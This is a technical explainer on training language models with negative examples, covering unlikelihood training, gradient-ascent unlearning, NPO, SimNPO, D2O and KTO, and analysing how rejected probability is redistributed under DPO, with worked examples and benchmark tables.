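Welleck and colleagues used the loss against repetition. Language models of the time often got stuck in loops when they always chose the most likely next token, and 44% of the four-word sequences in their model's continuations were duplicates, against 0.6% in human text. They first trained a model to treat every earlier word in the passage as unwanted unless it was the correct next word, which reduced the duplicates to 28%. They then had the model write its own continuations, in which a program marked the words in repeated sequences as unwanted. After 1,500 updates of this kind, the figure was 6%. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose only from 25.6 to 26.7. With beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations at once, crowdworkers preferred the final model's text to the baseline's 82% of the time.

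A program can recognize repetition perfectly, and when Welleck and colleagues trained on human text, the correct next word served as a replacement at each position. Harmful or mistaken answers rarely come with a perfect detector or a known replacement for each word.

### Gradient ascent and collapse

The simplest way to suppress a whole response is to reverse ordinary training and minimize log π(y⁻ | x). Researchers call this gradient ascent because it raises the usual prediction loss. Much of the work comes from machine unlearning, which tries to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training data, called the forget set.

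The loss has no lower bound. It is −2.3 when the response has a probability of .1 and −23 when the probability is one in ten billion. In a softmax over whole responses, the downward push on the score of y⁻ is 1 − π(y⁻ | x), which increases toward 1 as the response becomes less likely. Since the same parameters also produce every other response, training that continues long after y⁻ has become unlikely damages outputs that nobody wanted to change.

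Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) named this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. In their experiments with Llama 2 7B Chat, gradient ascent quickly reduced the model's general performance to zero and turned its answers into gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but the right time to stop varied from task to task with no recognizable pattern.

Gradient ascent can work when other loss terms support it. *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023) reports a lower rate of harmful output than full RLHF achieved, with no human-written good answers and about 2% of the computing time. Zhang and colleagues describe its loss as combining gradient ascent with training on uninformative replacement answers and a KL penalty on ordinary prompts. *Large Language Model Unlearning* recommends the approach for developers who want to stop undesirable responses rather than produce desirable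 ones. An example in *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) shows the difference. When asked about the most efficient way to kill people, the model began to answer before unlearning and printed a row of hash signs afterwards.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues fixed the unbounded loss by taking DPO and deleting the preferred response. What remains is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

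NPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + (π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))^β)

As the probability of y⁻ approaches zero, so does the loss, and it can go no lower. The gradient is the gradient of log π(y⁻ | x), exactly as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight:

W = 2π(y⁻ | x)^β / (π(y⁻ | x)^β + π₀(y⁻ | x)^β)

The weight is 1 at the start, when the trained model and the reference model are identical, and shrinks as the response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. With a very small β, the weight stays near 1 for so long that NPO becomes gradient ascent.

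The table compares how strongly three losses push down C's score when C starts with a probability of .30. It treats each response as a single unit and shows only the term that lowers that score.

| Probability of C | Unlikelihood | Gradient ascent | NPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| .30 | .30 | .70 | .70 |
| .03 | .03 | .97 | .86 |
| .003 | .003 | .997 | .77 |
| 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.00 | .18 |

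At this β, NPO's push fades slowly. It is still 18% as strong as gradient ascent's when C is ten billion times less likely than at the start. A 100-token response becomes that much less likely if each token loses only about a fifth of its probability.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that NPO moves away from the starting model exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The proof covers logistic regression, a much simpler model than a neural network, with nearly unrelated examples. The distance grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. NPO's distance still has no limit, but each doubling of the steps eventually adds only a fixed amount.

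### The TOFU experiments and what came after

The main test of NPO used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Zhang and colleagues started from a Llama 2 7B Chat model trained on all the authors, made it forget some of them, and compared the result with a model that had never been trained on those authors. Forget quality was the p-value of a statistical test for differences between the two models, and they counted values above .05 as meaningful forgetting. They also measured utility, which combines performance on the remaining authors with real-world knowledge.

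When the task was to forget 5% of the authors, only NPO and its variants got above .05. At 10%, only NPO with an added retain loss (ordinary likelihood training on the data to be kept) did so while largely preserving utility. With a heavier retain loss, this version could forget 50% or 90% of the authors with a utility above .55. Surprisingly, a moderate retain loss also improved forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain loss preserves the form of a good answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model behaves like one that never saw them.

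NPO is known for using only negative examples, but its best results depended on positive ones. Developers still often combine it with retained data to keep the model from losing general knowledge, as *CALIBURN* (2026) notes.

Later in 2024, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, identified a weakness in NPO's weight. Since it is about 1 for every example at the beginning, NPO starts out as gradient ascent and can do much of its damage before the weight fades. It also measures progress from the reference model, so it can spend effort on responses that were never likely. Their replacement, SimNPO, uses the average log-probability per token:

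SimNPO loss = (2/β) × log(1 + π(y⁻ | x)^(β/|y⁻|))

The table shows their results for forgetting 5% of the TOFU authors, averaged over five runs. NPO and SimNPO both include a retain loss.

| Method | Forget quality | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained without the authors | 1.00 | .62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000000002 | .00 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.000000004 | .56 |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.000000002 | .57 |
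| NPO | .79 | .57 |
| SimNPO | .99 | .58 |

SimNPO gave up the tie to the reference model, and *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) found that it often drifts far from that model and loses much of its usefulness, even with a retain loss. In *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026), a model that scored 58.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, scored 43.7% after NPO and 49.5% after SimNPO. A newer method, ReVa, kept the score at 57.6%. (*Unlearners Can Lie* attributes the damage partly to NPO's loss being unbounded like gradient ascent's, which the formula contradicts. Its other explanation is sound: a model can lower the loss by raising arbitrary unrelated tokens.)

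Some recent work specifies what the model should produce instead of the unwanted response. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) criticizes NPO for not defining the scope of what to forget, and a related variant of gradient ascent for also failing to control the replacement answer. *CiPO* (2026) returns to preference pairs and the goal of outranking. It generates a counterfactual answer and uses the SimPO loss to train the model to prefer that answer over the one to be forgotten.

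### D2O: the model's own samples as the alternative

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, applied learning from bad examples to harmful answers instead of private facts. They had found that many preferred responses in safety data were barely less harmful than the dispreferred ones, and some were toxic. DPO raises such responses because they won a comparison. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization or D2O, discards the human-labelled winners and puts the model's own outputs in their place:

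D2O loss = −log σ( (β/K) × sum of log(π(yᵢ | x) / π₀(yᵢ | x)) over K samples − α × log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x)) )

For each prompt, D2O has the model generate K responses, 11 in the main experiment. Training raises the probability of each one with 1/K of the usual strength and lowers the probability of the response that humans marked as harmful. One bad sample has little effect because it is averaged with the other ten. As with DPO, both the increase and the decrease weaken as the difference between the generated responses and the harmful one grows. When α equals β, as in the experiments, D2O also doesn't determine the absolute level of the probabilities.

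Duan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B, an early open model, on about 14,000 prompts from a safety data set. Two reward models scored harmfulness and helpfulness, and GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's. The win rates don't count ties as wins, so a figure below 50% doesn't necessarily mean that the model got worse.

| Training | Harmfulness (lower is better) | Helpfulness (higher is better) | Wins over Alpaca |
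|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 | −11.86 | n/a |
| Likelihood on preferred responses | −0.35 | −12.18 | 35% |
| Gradient ascent on dispreferred responses | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on human pairs | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO with the model's own samples as preferred | −2.97 | −11.88 | 52% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without the samples | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D2O without special instructions for sampling | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

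The last two rows show that the gain depended on good samples. Without any samples, D2O reduces to NPO's loss, and most of the improvement disappears. Nearly all of it disappears if the model generates its samples without special instructions, which included moral ones. D2O therefore doesn't need humans to label good answers, but it does need people to supply the instructions that produce them. Duan and colleagues describe the gradient ascent result as catastrophic unlearning, but the model's MMLU score was the same as before, so this run seems to have changed little.

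These results belong to a model from 2023. Even then, D2O reduced helpfulness, which Duan and colleagues list among its limitations.

### KTO: labels on single responses

Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from responses that somebody has marked as desirable or undesirable, with no need for pairs. Unlikelihood training had used such labels earlier, but Ethayarajh and colleagues cite a comparison in which it did worse than supervised training with a good-or-bad tag on each example. Their own loss borrows from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point:

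loss for a desirable response = λ_D × (1 − σ(β(r − z)))

loss for an undesirable response = λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z − r)))

Here r is log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), and λ_D and λ_U weight the two kinds of example. The reference point z is the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. Because sampling is slow, KTO estimates z by pairing prompts with responses to other prompts in the same batch. It doesn't backpropagate through z.

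KTO pushes an undesirable response down hardest when r equals z. The push fades once the response has become unlikely, as in NPO, but it also fades if the response has become much more likely than under the reference model. At β = 0.1, a gap of 46 between r and z in either direction leaves 4% of the maximum push. NPO's weight would approach 2 for a response that had become that much more likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see ignoring such examples as an advantage because they may be mislabeled. However, KTO may also never learn from a difficult example that is labeled correctly.

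KTO's performance depends on this fading, especially on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced the curve with a straight line, which makes the push constant as in gradient ascent, accuracy on that benchmark fell from 52.6% to 6.1%, while scores on other benchmarks fell much less. Standard KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. In one comparison, it solved 53.5% of the grade-school mathematics problems in GSM8K, compared with 40% for DPO.

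KTO doesn't guarantee rejecting, though. In the four-response example with β = 0.1, if A is desirable and C undesirable, the sum of their losses falls from 1.000 at the start to 0.991 for the harmful D-dominant distribution. While r is close to z, the loss curve is almost straight, so z cancels between the two examples and leaves the margin, as in DPO.

### The case for prohibitions

If losses of this kind can work as well as preference training, negative information may be better suited to the task. Cheng (2026) argues for this in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment*, a position paper without new experiments. Which response is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they want, and these considerations affect one another. For example, the right amount of detail depends on the reader's expertise and also changes what counts as concise. A rater has to reduce all this to one choice,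 which can end up reflecting features that merely accompany quality, such as agreement with the user. Cheng attributes sycophancy to this.

Cheng describes prohibitions as discrete. A response either contains malware or it doesn't, and anyone can check this without knowing what else people value. Prohibitions also accumulate. A new prohibition can only remove responses from the permitted set, whereas a new preference can conflict with an old one. Cheng concludes that after enough prohibitions, any response still permitted will be approximately acceptable.

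The claim about accumulation is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Cheng's examples of prohibitions are generating malware, fabricating citations, revealing private data and contradicting established facts. Answering every question with "I don't know" or a row of hash signs violates none of them. A developer could also prohibit useless answers, but whether an answer is useless depends on who is asking and why, and prohibitions were supposed to avoid that dependence. Some of Cheng's prohibitions depend on context too. A novelist may want a character to contradict established facts, and a user may ask for their own private data.

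Cheng replies that the model can already write good answers, so the probability taken from errors will go to plausible alternatives. Cheng cites work on mathematical reasoning in which training only on wrong answers matched ordinary reinforcement learning. But penalizing errors doesn't determine where the removed probability goes. Much of it can go to whatever output was already most likely (the squeezing effect), which may also be bad.

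The methods Cheng cites support the argument less than they appear to. NPO did best with a retain loss, and D2O failed without well-chosen samples to make more likely. Cheng reads KTO as giving more weight to bad examples than to good ones, but its default weights are equal, and Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving desirable examples 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. Halving λ_D, the weight on desirable examples, reduced accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard from 52.6% to 30.5%. However, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may suit tasks such as preventing toxicity. Constitutional AI, another of Cheng's examples, trains a preference model on an AI's choices between pairs of responses, so it relies on comparisons as well as principles.

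Cheng concedes that helpfulness, creativity and appropriate tone may be hard to define by what to avoid, and proposes using prohibitions for safety, accuracy and consistency and preferences for the rest. One of Duan and colleagues' experiments fits this division. When they gave D2O better positive examples, selected with GPT-4o, the harmfulness score of a Phi-3-mini model barely changed, from −15.1 to −15.4, but its helpfulness score rose from −2.2 to 0.8.

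The concession may go too far for creativity. Ling, Kong and colleagues (*Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models*, 2026) told models to be sycophantic, collected their answers to 400 prompts, and then used NPO-type losses to suppress those answers when the instruction was absent. On one set of questions, Llama 3 8B Instruct had sided with the user's stated opinion 98.6% of the time. NPO reduced this to 64.4%, and the best variant to 50.4%, which is about chance. DPO left it at 98.4%. A judge model preferred the best variant's creative writing to the original's 88% of the time, and the model's mathematics score didn't suffer. Two other creativity measures rose much less, from 40.2 to 42.0 and from 81.6 to 82.5, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Training removed a habit that seems to have been suppressing creativity, without using examples that defined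 creativity. This can help only if the model is already capable of something better.

A model can lower such a loss while keeping the unwanted behavior, because making the first few tokens of a response improbable makes the whole response improbable. In the same experiments, Ling and colleagues found that the gradient was concentrated on openings such as "You are absolutely right!", and a model that drops the phrase can still agree with the user in other words. Their variant therefore gives the first 15 tokens a tenth or less of the normal weight. Compared with SimNPO, it reduced sycophancy by only about half a point on the main test set with Llama, but by four points with Qwen2.5 7B on philosophy, a subject absent from the training prompts.

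## Where the removed probability goes

The softmax largely determines which responses gain the probability that a rejected response loses. Most of it goes to the response that was already most likely. If the rejected response was unlikely to begin with, the most likely response can also gain probability at the expense of responses that nobody rejected.

### The update to the scores

Suppose that each response has its own score z, and that training can change every score freely. (Researchers call these scores logits.) The softmax then gives

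log π(C) = z(C) − log(sum of e^z(y) over all responses y)

Training can lower this quantity by lowering C's score or by raising the other scores, which increases the sum. Gradient descent does both. The derivative of log π(C) is 1 − π(C) with respect to C's own score and −π(y) with respect to the score of any other response y. A step of size η therefore makes these changes:

z(C) falls by η × (1 − π(C))

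z(y) rises by η × π(y), for every other response y

Training against a rejected response reverses the sign of the likelihood-training update. The most likely responses get the largest increase in score because they contribute most to the sum that normalizes the probabilities. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) gives the example of a rejected output with a score of −10 and a favourite with a score of 10, where raising the favourite's score is the most effective way to enlarge the sum.

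If training lowered only C's score, the probability of every alternative would rise by the same factor, so their relative probabilities would stay the same, as in Korbak and colleagues' ideal for a dialogue system that must never curse. The softmax's normalization alone can't favour one alternative over another. The concentration of probability comes from the unequal increases in the other scores. *SPS* (2026) instead attributes the concentration to normalization, in a derivation that changes only the rejected token's score.

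### Rejecting a likely response and an unlikely one

The table shows one step with η = 1 from each of two starting points, which assign the same four probabilities to different responses. Entropy, the average of −log π(y), measures how spread out a distribution is. For four responses, it ranges from 0 to 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

| Distribution | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
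| C likely, before | .25 | .10 | .60 | .05 | 1.03 |
| C likely, after | .362 | .125 | .454 | .059 | 1.15 |
| C unlikely, before | .60 | .25 | .05 | .10 | 1.03 |
| C unlikely, after | .708 | .208 | .013 | .072 | 0.81 |

When C is likely, its score falls by .40, while the scores of A, B and D rise by .25, .10 and .05. Multiplying each starting probability by e to the power of its score change gives .321, .111, .402 and .053 for A to D. Dividing each result by their sum, .886, gives the new probabilities. C loses .146, of which about three quarters goes to A and the rest goes to B and D.

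When C is unlikely, its score falls by .95, while the scores of A, B and D rise by .60, .25 and .10. C's probability falls by only .037, but A's rises by .108, with the difference coming from B and D. B loses a sixth of its probability, even though it is as good as A and nobody rejected it. Removing C and keeping the ratios among the other responses fixed would have raised B's probability to .26.

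A first-order approximation in *F-GRPO* (2026) makes it possible to work out who gains. For a small change in scores, a response's probability changes in proportion to the difference between its own score change and the average change, weighted by probability. Inserting the update above gives, for any response y other than C,

change in π(y) ≈ η × π(y) × (π(y) + π(C) − S)

S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all responses, which is .435 at both starting points. An alternative's probability rises only if it and C's probability add up to more than S. With C at .60, every alternative meets this condition. With C at .05, an alternative's probability must be above .385, and only A's is. Since S cannot exceed the largest probability in the distribution, a small step that rejects the model's most likely response raises the probability of every alternative.

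Repeating the step eventually concentrates the probability, whichever starting point is used. If training rejects C five times from the starting point where C is likely, the probabilities end at about .93, .045, .004 and .016. B rises to .143 after two steps, then falls to about .045 as C becomes rare and A continues to grow.

Concentration is harmless for someone who wants a single answer and whose model already favours a good one. But suppose A and D swap probabilities, so that the harmful D starts at .60 and C at .05. Rejecting C then raises D to .71 and the combined probability of the two bad responses from .65 to .72, so the model gets worse even though C was correctly judged to be bad.

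### The squeezing effect in experiments

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) call this redistribution of probability the squeezing effect. They proved that, for a softmax classifier with fixed input features, a gradient step against one output lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. Other likely outputs also tend to gain probability and unlikely ones to lose it, especially if the distribution is already peaked or the rejected output is already improbable, but they describe these as trends rather than proven results.

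They illustrated this with a 50-class classifier. When all classes were about equally likely, the probability taken from a rejected class spread evenly over the rest. They then started from a distribution that favoured classes 5 to 11. Rejecting class 11, the most likely, mainly raised the probabilities of classes 6, 9 and 10 and left the others almost unchanged. Rejecting class 42, which had a probability of about one in 100,000, raised the probability of class 11 and sharply lowered those of all the others, including classes 6, 9 and 10.

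Ren and Sutherland ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback, using Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probabilities of the recorded pair, ChatGPT's rephrasings of both responses, answers to other questions, and random strings of words. Almost all of these probabilities fell, including that of the preferred response.

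To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland went through the preferred response position by position and added up the log-probabilities of the model's most likely next tokens. This sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs (passes through the data). By comparison, supervised fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred response from −130 to −90. The rise in the sum shows that the model's next-token distributions had become much more peaked. The sum is not the log-probability of a response the model would write, because each token continues the preferred text rather than the tokens picked before it. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this peakedness contributes to the repetition in some DPO models, such as thanking the user again and again.

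Two further results fit their explanation. Longer supervised fine-tuning, which makes the distribution more peaked before DPO begins, made the probability of the other responses fall faster during DPO. When they fine-tuned a model on both responses of each pair, so that y⁻ was likely when DPO started, the probability of the other responses fell more slowly and the most likely tokens gained less. When the models were compared after four epochs of DPO, GPT-3.5 Turbo preferred this model's answers to the standard model's 69% of the time, and Claude 3 Haiku preferred them 60% of the time.

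Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, repeated the comparison with Pythia 410M on HH-RLHF. The table gives changes in log-probability relative to the model before DPO.

| Training | Preferred responses | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | −12.2 | −20.3 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 |

Under plain DPO, dispreferred responses fell by 26.4, and unrelated responses fell by about as much. The most likely tokens gained 5.9. Fine-tuning on both responses reduced the drop in unrelated responses by about a quarter but did not help the preferred ones. When Mouiche and Bahi weakened the push on y⁻ as it became less likely, unrelated responses fell by less than 4. That supports the idea that pushing on improbable responses causes most of the harm. But IPO also did much better than DPO without singling out improbable responses, so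 some of the benefit may come simply from pushing less.

The same problem may affect models that take images as input. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that many dispreferred responses for these models are trivially wrong, and that DPO keeps lowering their probability long after the model has learned to avoid them. DPO's weight on each pair shrinks as the margin grows, but in their view too slowly. Their method multiplies the dispreferred term by a number that approaches zero as the average log-probability of the response's tokens falls. It also takes most dispreferred responses from the model being trained. On MMBench, a broad test of visual understanding, Qwen2.5-VL 72B scored 84.9 before training, 86.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 84.9 after DPO and 89.6 after the new method.

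These scores are indirect evidence, since a benchmark doesn't measure where the removed probability went. The method also changes the fine-tuning stage before DPO. This change is supposed to keep dispreferred responses from becoming too improbable, but its formula penalizes the model only when those responses become too probable.

*MaPPO* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses "squeezing" differently, to mean a fall in the probability of both the preferred and dispreferred responses. Such a fall is consistent with squeezing in the sense used here but doesn't establish it, because the removed probability could have spread across many other responses.

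### Expected reward and the missing factor

Reinforcement learning also makes bad responses less likely, but it does so by maximizing the average reward over the model's own responses. If C has a reward of −1, it contributes −π(C) to that average, so training lowers π(C) rather than log π(C). The derivative of π(C) is π(C) times the derivative of log π(C), so each change in the scores is only π(C) times as large as it would be if training lowered log π(C).

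| Probability of C | Push on C's score, lowering log π(C) | Push on C's score, lowering π(C) |
|---|---|---|
| .60 | .40 | .24 |
| .05 | .95 | .048 |
| .00001 | 1.00 | .00001 |

The log-likelihood loss pushes more than twice as hard on C when its probability is .05 as when it is .60, while the expected-reward loss pushes only a fifth as hard. With the extra factor, one step from the starting point where C is unlikely gives probabilities of .606, .248, .047 and .099, so B loses almost no probability.

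This factor of π(C) can come from sampling. A basic reinforcement learning algorithm applies the full log-likelihood push each time the model produces C, but that happens in only a fraction π(C) of its attempts, so the average push is scaled by π(C). A response in a fixed data set comes up once per epoch however improbable it is, so the factor is missing. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) gives the standard correction: multiply the update by the response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio can become extremely large or close to zero for long responses, so most implementations apply a separate ratio to each token.

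DPO has no such correction. It starts with the same weight on every pair, even if y⁻ was extremely improbable from the outset.

Without the correction or a fading weight, a log-likelihood loss amounts to gradient ascent on the stored bad responses and carries the same risk of collapse. Early stopping, subtracting a baseline from the reward, and adding a KL penalty all help, but according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), they work by partly or fully ignoring the bad responses, which limits how much a model can learn from them.

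The factor of π(C) changes the size of a step but not its direction. If steps are small and the scores can be adjusted freely, both losses take the four responses through the same sequence of distributions. When C's probability has fallen to .01, for example, B has the same probability under either loss. But as C becomes rare, the steps shrink almost to zero under the expected-reward loss, while under the log-likelihood loss they are larger than ever.

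### On-policy and off-policy negatives

A long response always has a tiny probability, so the effect of rejecting it in a real model depends on how likely each token is given the text before it. Dispreferred responses from people or other models may contain many tokens to which the current model gives almost no probability. If the model gives its most likely next token a probability of .97 and training rejects a token with .00001, S is at least .94, and only the most likely token can gain probability. In a response sampled from the model itself, most tokens were likely when they were sampled. Rejecting a token that was the most likely one at its position raises the probability of all the alternatives there, at least for a small step.

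Ren and Sutherland think this is one reason on-policy versions of DPO tend to do better. They also point out that PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, automatically avoids pushing hard on improbable outputs.

The clearest evidence that rejection can leave a distribution spread out comes from training on math problems. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, sampling eight answers to each. In a version that learned only from the model's wrong answers, entropy on test problems stayed close to the original model's throughout training, while accuracy improved. Entropy dropped quickly in a version that learned only from correct answers.

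Zhu and colleagues attribute this to training on wrong answers, which moves probability to other plausible candidates according to the probabilities the model already assigns them. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) starts from essentially the same formula and reaches the opposite conclusion, that negative feedback makes already likely candidates even more likely and speeds up an irreversible collapse.

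Both sides are partly right. The alternatives' scores grow in proportion to their probabilities, so the likelier alternatives gain proportionally more. Their ratios would stay the same only if each probability grew by the same factor. Even when C is likely, one step raises the ratio of A to B from 2.5 to 2.9. Entropy also rises in that step, because C was dominant and became less likely. Unequal gains among the alternatives don't amount to a collapse, and the measured entropy didn't collapse either.

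Rejection therefore spreads probability when it targets something the model currently favours and stops once the model no longer favours it. It concentrates probability when the target is already improbable, especially if the model has one strong favourite. On-policy sampling makes spreading more common but doesn't guarantee it, since a model sometimes samples an improbable token. Training that reuses a response the model sampled earlier may also lower the probability of something the model no longer produces, as in the five-step example.

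The probabilities the model already assigns to responses matter as much as where the responses come from. Zhu and colleagues say their approach is most useful when the base model already reasons well, which means many of the alternatives to a wrong answer are good.

### What changes when parameters are shared

The four-response example only lowers a rejected response, but DPO also raises a preferred one. Suppose that training raises log π(B) and lowers log π(C) with equal strength, starting from the distribution where C is unlikely. The changes to A's and D's scores cancel exactly, leaving B's score up by 1 and C's down by 1. The new probabilities of A, B, C and D are about .43, .49, .01 and .07. There is no squeezing, because A, initially the most likely response, loses probability.

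Ren acknowledges this result, and also an objection by Razin and colleagues that a one-step analysis can't capture the full dynamics. Ren replies that the cancellation requires both responses to have the same preceding text, so it holds only until they diverge. After that, the upward and downward pushes apply to different contexts, and their effect depends on how the network's shared parameters carry changes from one context to another.

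In a small experiment, Ren tested whether squeezing can build up by training a model on random sequences. The model had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the one before it, using fixed random features and one output layer for all contexts. Raising the probability of some sequences made its predictions flatter. When training also lowered the probability of other sequences with equal strength, the predictions became more peaked. The random data favoured no token, so the peaks must have come from the training process. Real networks also change their internal features during training, but this model's features were held fixed.

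Because the network uses the same parameters for every response, rejecting one response can also change the probability of others that resemble it. The four-response example omits this effect, so B and D differ only in their starting probabilities when training rejects C. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the probability of rephrased dispreferred responses fell faster than that of rephrased preferred ones, although DPO trained on neither. If the network represents C and D similarly, rejecting C may also lower D's probability, even if D is a good answer and the softmax update alone would have raised it.

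## The fall in probability of preferred responses under DPO

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that raters preferred. Razin and colleagues formally define this likelihood displacement by comparing the model before and after training. Displacement has occurred over a data set if both the loss and the average of log π(y⁺ | x) have fallen. For a single pair, it has occurred if log π(y⁺ | x) has fallen.

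Whether displacement does harm depends on which responses gain the probability. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if those responses are as good as y⁺, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In the four-response example, users would hardly notice if A lost probability to B, but they would get harmful answers if A lost it to D.

Some papers use the term differently. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) uses "probability displacement" for a tendency of both responses' probabilities to go to zero, which is a much stronger claim than that they fall. Whether a probability has fallen also depends on the starting point of the comparison. *ACPO* (2026) tracked DPO on models that take images as input. The reward that DPO implies for preferred responses rose briefly and then declined to about +2, while the reward for dispreferred responses dropped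 to −25. A positive reward means a response is still more probable than under the reference model. If training started from that model, the preferred responses gained probability overall, and what *ACPO* calls displacement is a fall from a peak.

### Why free scores can't produce it

Suppose that y⁺ and y⁻ are single tokens that follow the same prompt, and that training can change every token's score freely. As in the earlier example that raised B and lowered C, the two pushes cancel for all other tokens, so a step of size η changes only the scores of y⁺ and y⁻, by +η and −η. (Here η includes the weight that DPO gives the pair.) To first order, subtracting the probability-weighted average of these changes gives

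change in log π(y⁺) ≈ η × (1 − π(y⁺) + π(y⁻))

The bracket can't be negative, because π(y⁺) is at most one. If the preferred token has a probability of 0.25 and the dispreferred one 0.05, a step of 0.1 raises the preferred token's probability to 0.27.

The conclusion also holds for longer responses if each context has its own free scores. The pushes cancel while the two responses share an opening, and the formula applies at the first token where they differ. After that, the contexts of y⁺ receive only upward pushes. Displacement therefore requires shared parameters, through which a push on one token or context also affects others.

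*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling gradient entanglement and derives general conditions for each probability to rise or fall. For DPO, a small step lowers log π(y⁺) if

⟨∇ log π(y⁺), ∇ log π(y⁻)⟩ > ‖∇ log π(y⁺)‖²

The left side is the inner product of the two gradients, which is large if they are long and point in similar directions. The right side is the squared length of the preferred response's gradient. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so the condition holds only if the gradient of y⁻ is longer than that of y⁺ and points partly in the same direction.

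### One prompt and one token

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to complications such as large data sets and long responses. Razin and colleagues removed these complications by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. They took statements about the idea that the ends justify the means from a data set on personality traits, and asked the model whether it would say each one. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 such prompts, they picked one at random and ran 100 steps of DPO on it. They repeated this ten times for each pair of answers and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

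The table gives the largest average fall in the preferred token's probability between any two steps. If the preferred token was regularly among the three tokens that gained most, the table also gives its net gain over the 100 steps.

| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Largest fall | Notable tokens that rose | Net gain by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | .96 to .27 | Variants of "yes" | .18 |
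| OLMo 1B | No over Never | .85 to .01 | Variants of "no", but also "Yes" | n/a |
| Gemma 2B | Yes over No | .99 to .77 | Variants of "yes" | .71 |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | .65 to .44 | Variants of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" | .84 |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | .99 to .03 | Variants of "yes" | n/a |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | .98 to .39 | Variants of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" | .86 |

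The falls range from .21 to .96. When the two answers were close in meaning, tokens with the opposite meaning sometimes became more probable. After five steps of training OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by .40 on average, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained the most probability in all eight runs that Razin and colleagues kept.

These falls are less alarming than they look, because in four of the six settings the preferred token ended above its starting probability. Llama's "Sure" dropped to .39 at some point and still finished .86 higher than it began. The rise of "Yes" in OLMo was also brief. By step 25, the tokens that had gained the most probability were "no" and "No" with a space in front, which are separate tokens but the same answer to any reader. In Gemma, "yes" or "Yeah" was among the top gainers in at most three of the ten runs. Still, a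 developer who stopped OLMo's training after five steps would have a model more likely to output "Yes", although the only training example ranked one negative answer above another.

In models without the fine-tuning stage, the probability of the preferred response fell by .10 to .99, though only Gemma shifted toward answers with a different meaning. With IPO at a tenth of the learning rate, it fell by .01 to .87. When OLMo was trained with IPO to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "Yes" had risen by .50 after 25 steps, but variants of "no" later became dominant again.

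### How preferring "No" can raise "Yes"

To score possible next tokens, a language model first turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, its unembedding W, and the token's score is the inner product of W and h. Razin and colleagues analyse training as if it could set both lists freely, which ignores how the rest of the network produces h.

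When training raises the score of y⁺ and lowers the score of y⁻, the hidden embedding moves in the direction W₊ − W₋, the difference between their unembeddings. Every token whose unembedding points in a similar direction also gets a higher score. If the two answers are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the meaning of y⁺.

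In a toy version, each unembedding is a single number, with 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", as if "Never" were a stronger "No". Fixed offsets in the scores set the starting probabilities. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1 − (−2) = 1, which points toward "Yes". If the hidden embedding moves one unit in that direction, the scores of "Yes", "No" and "Never" change by +1, −1 and −2.

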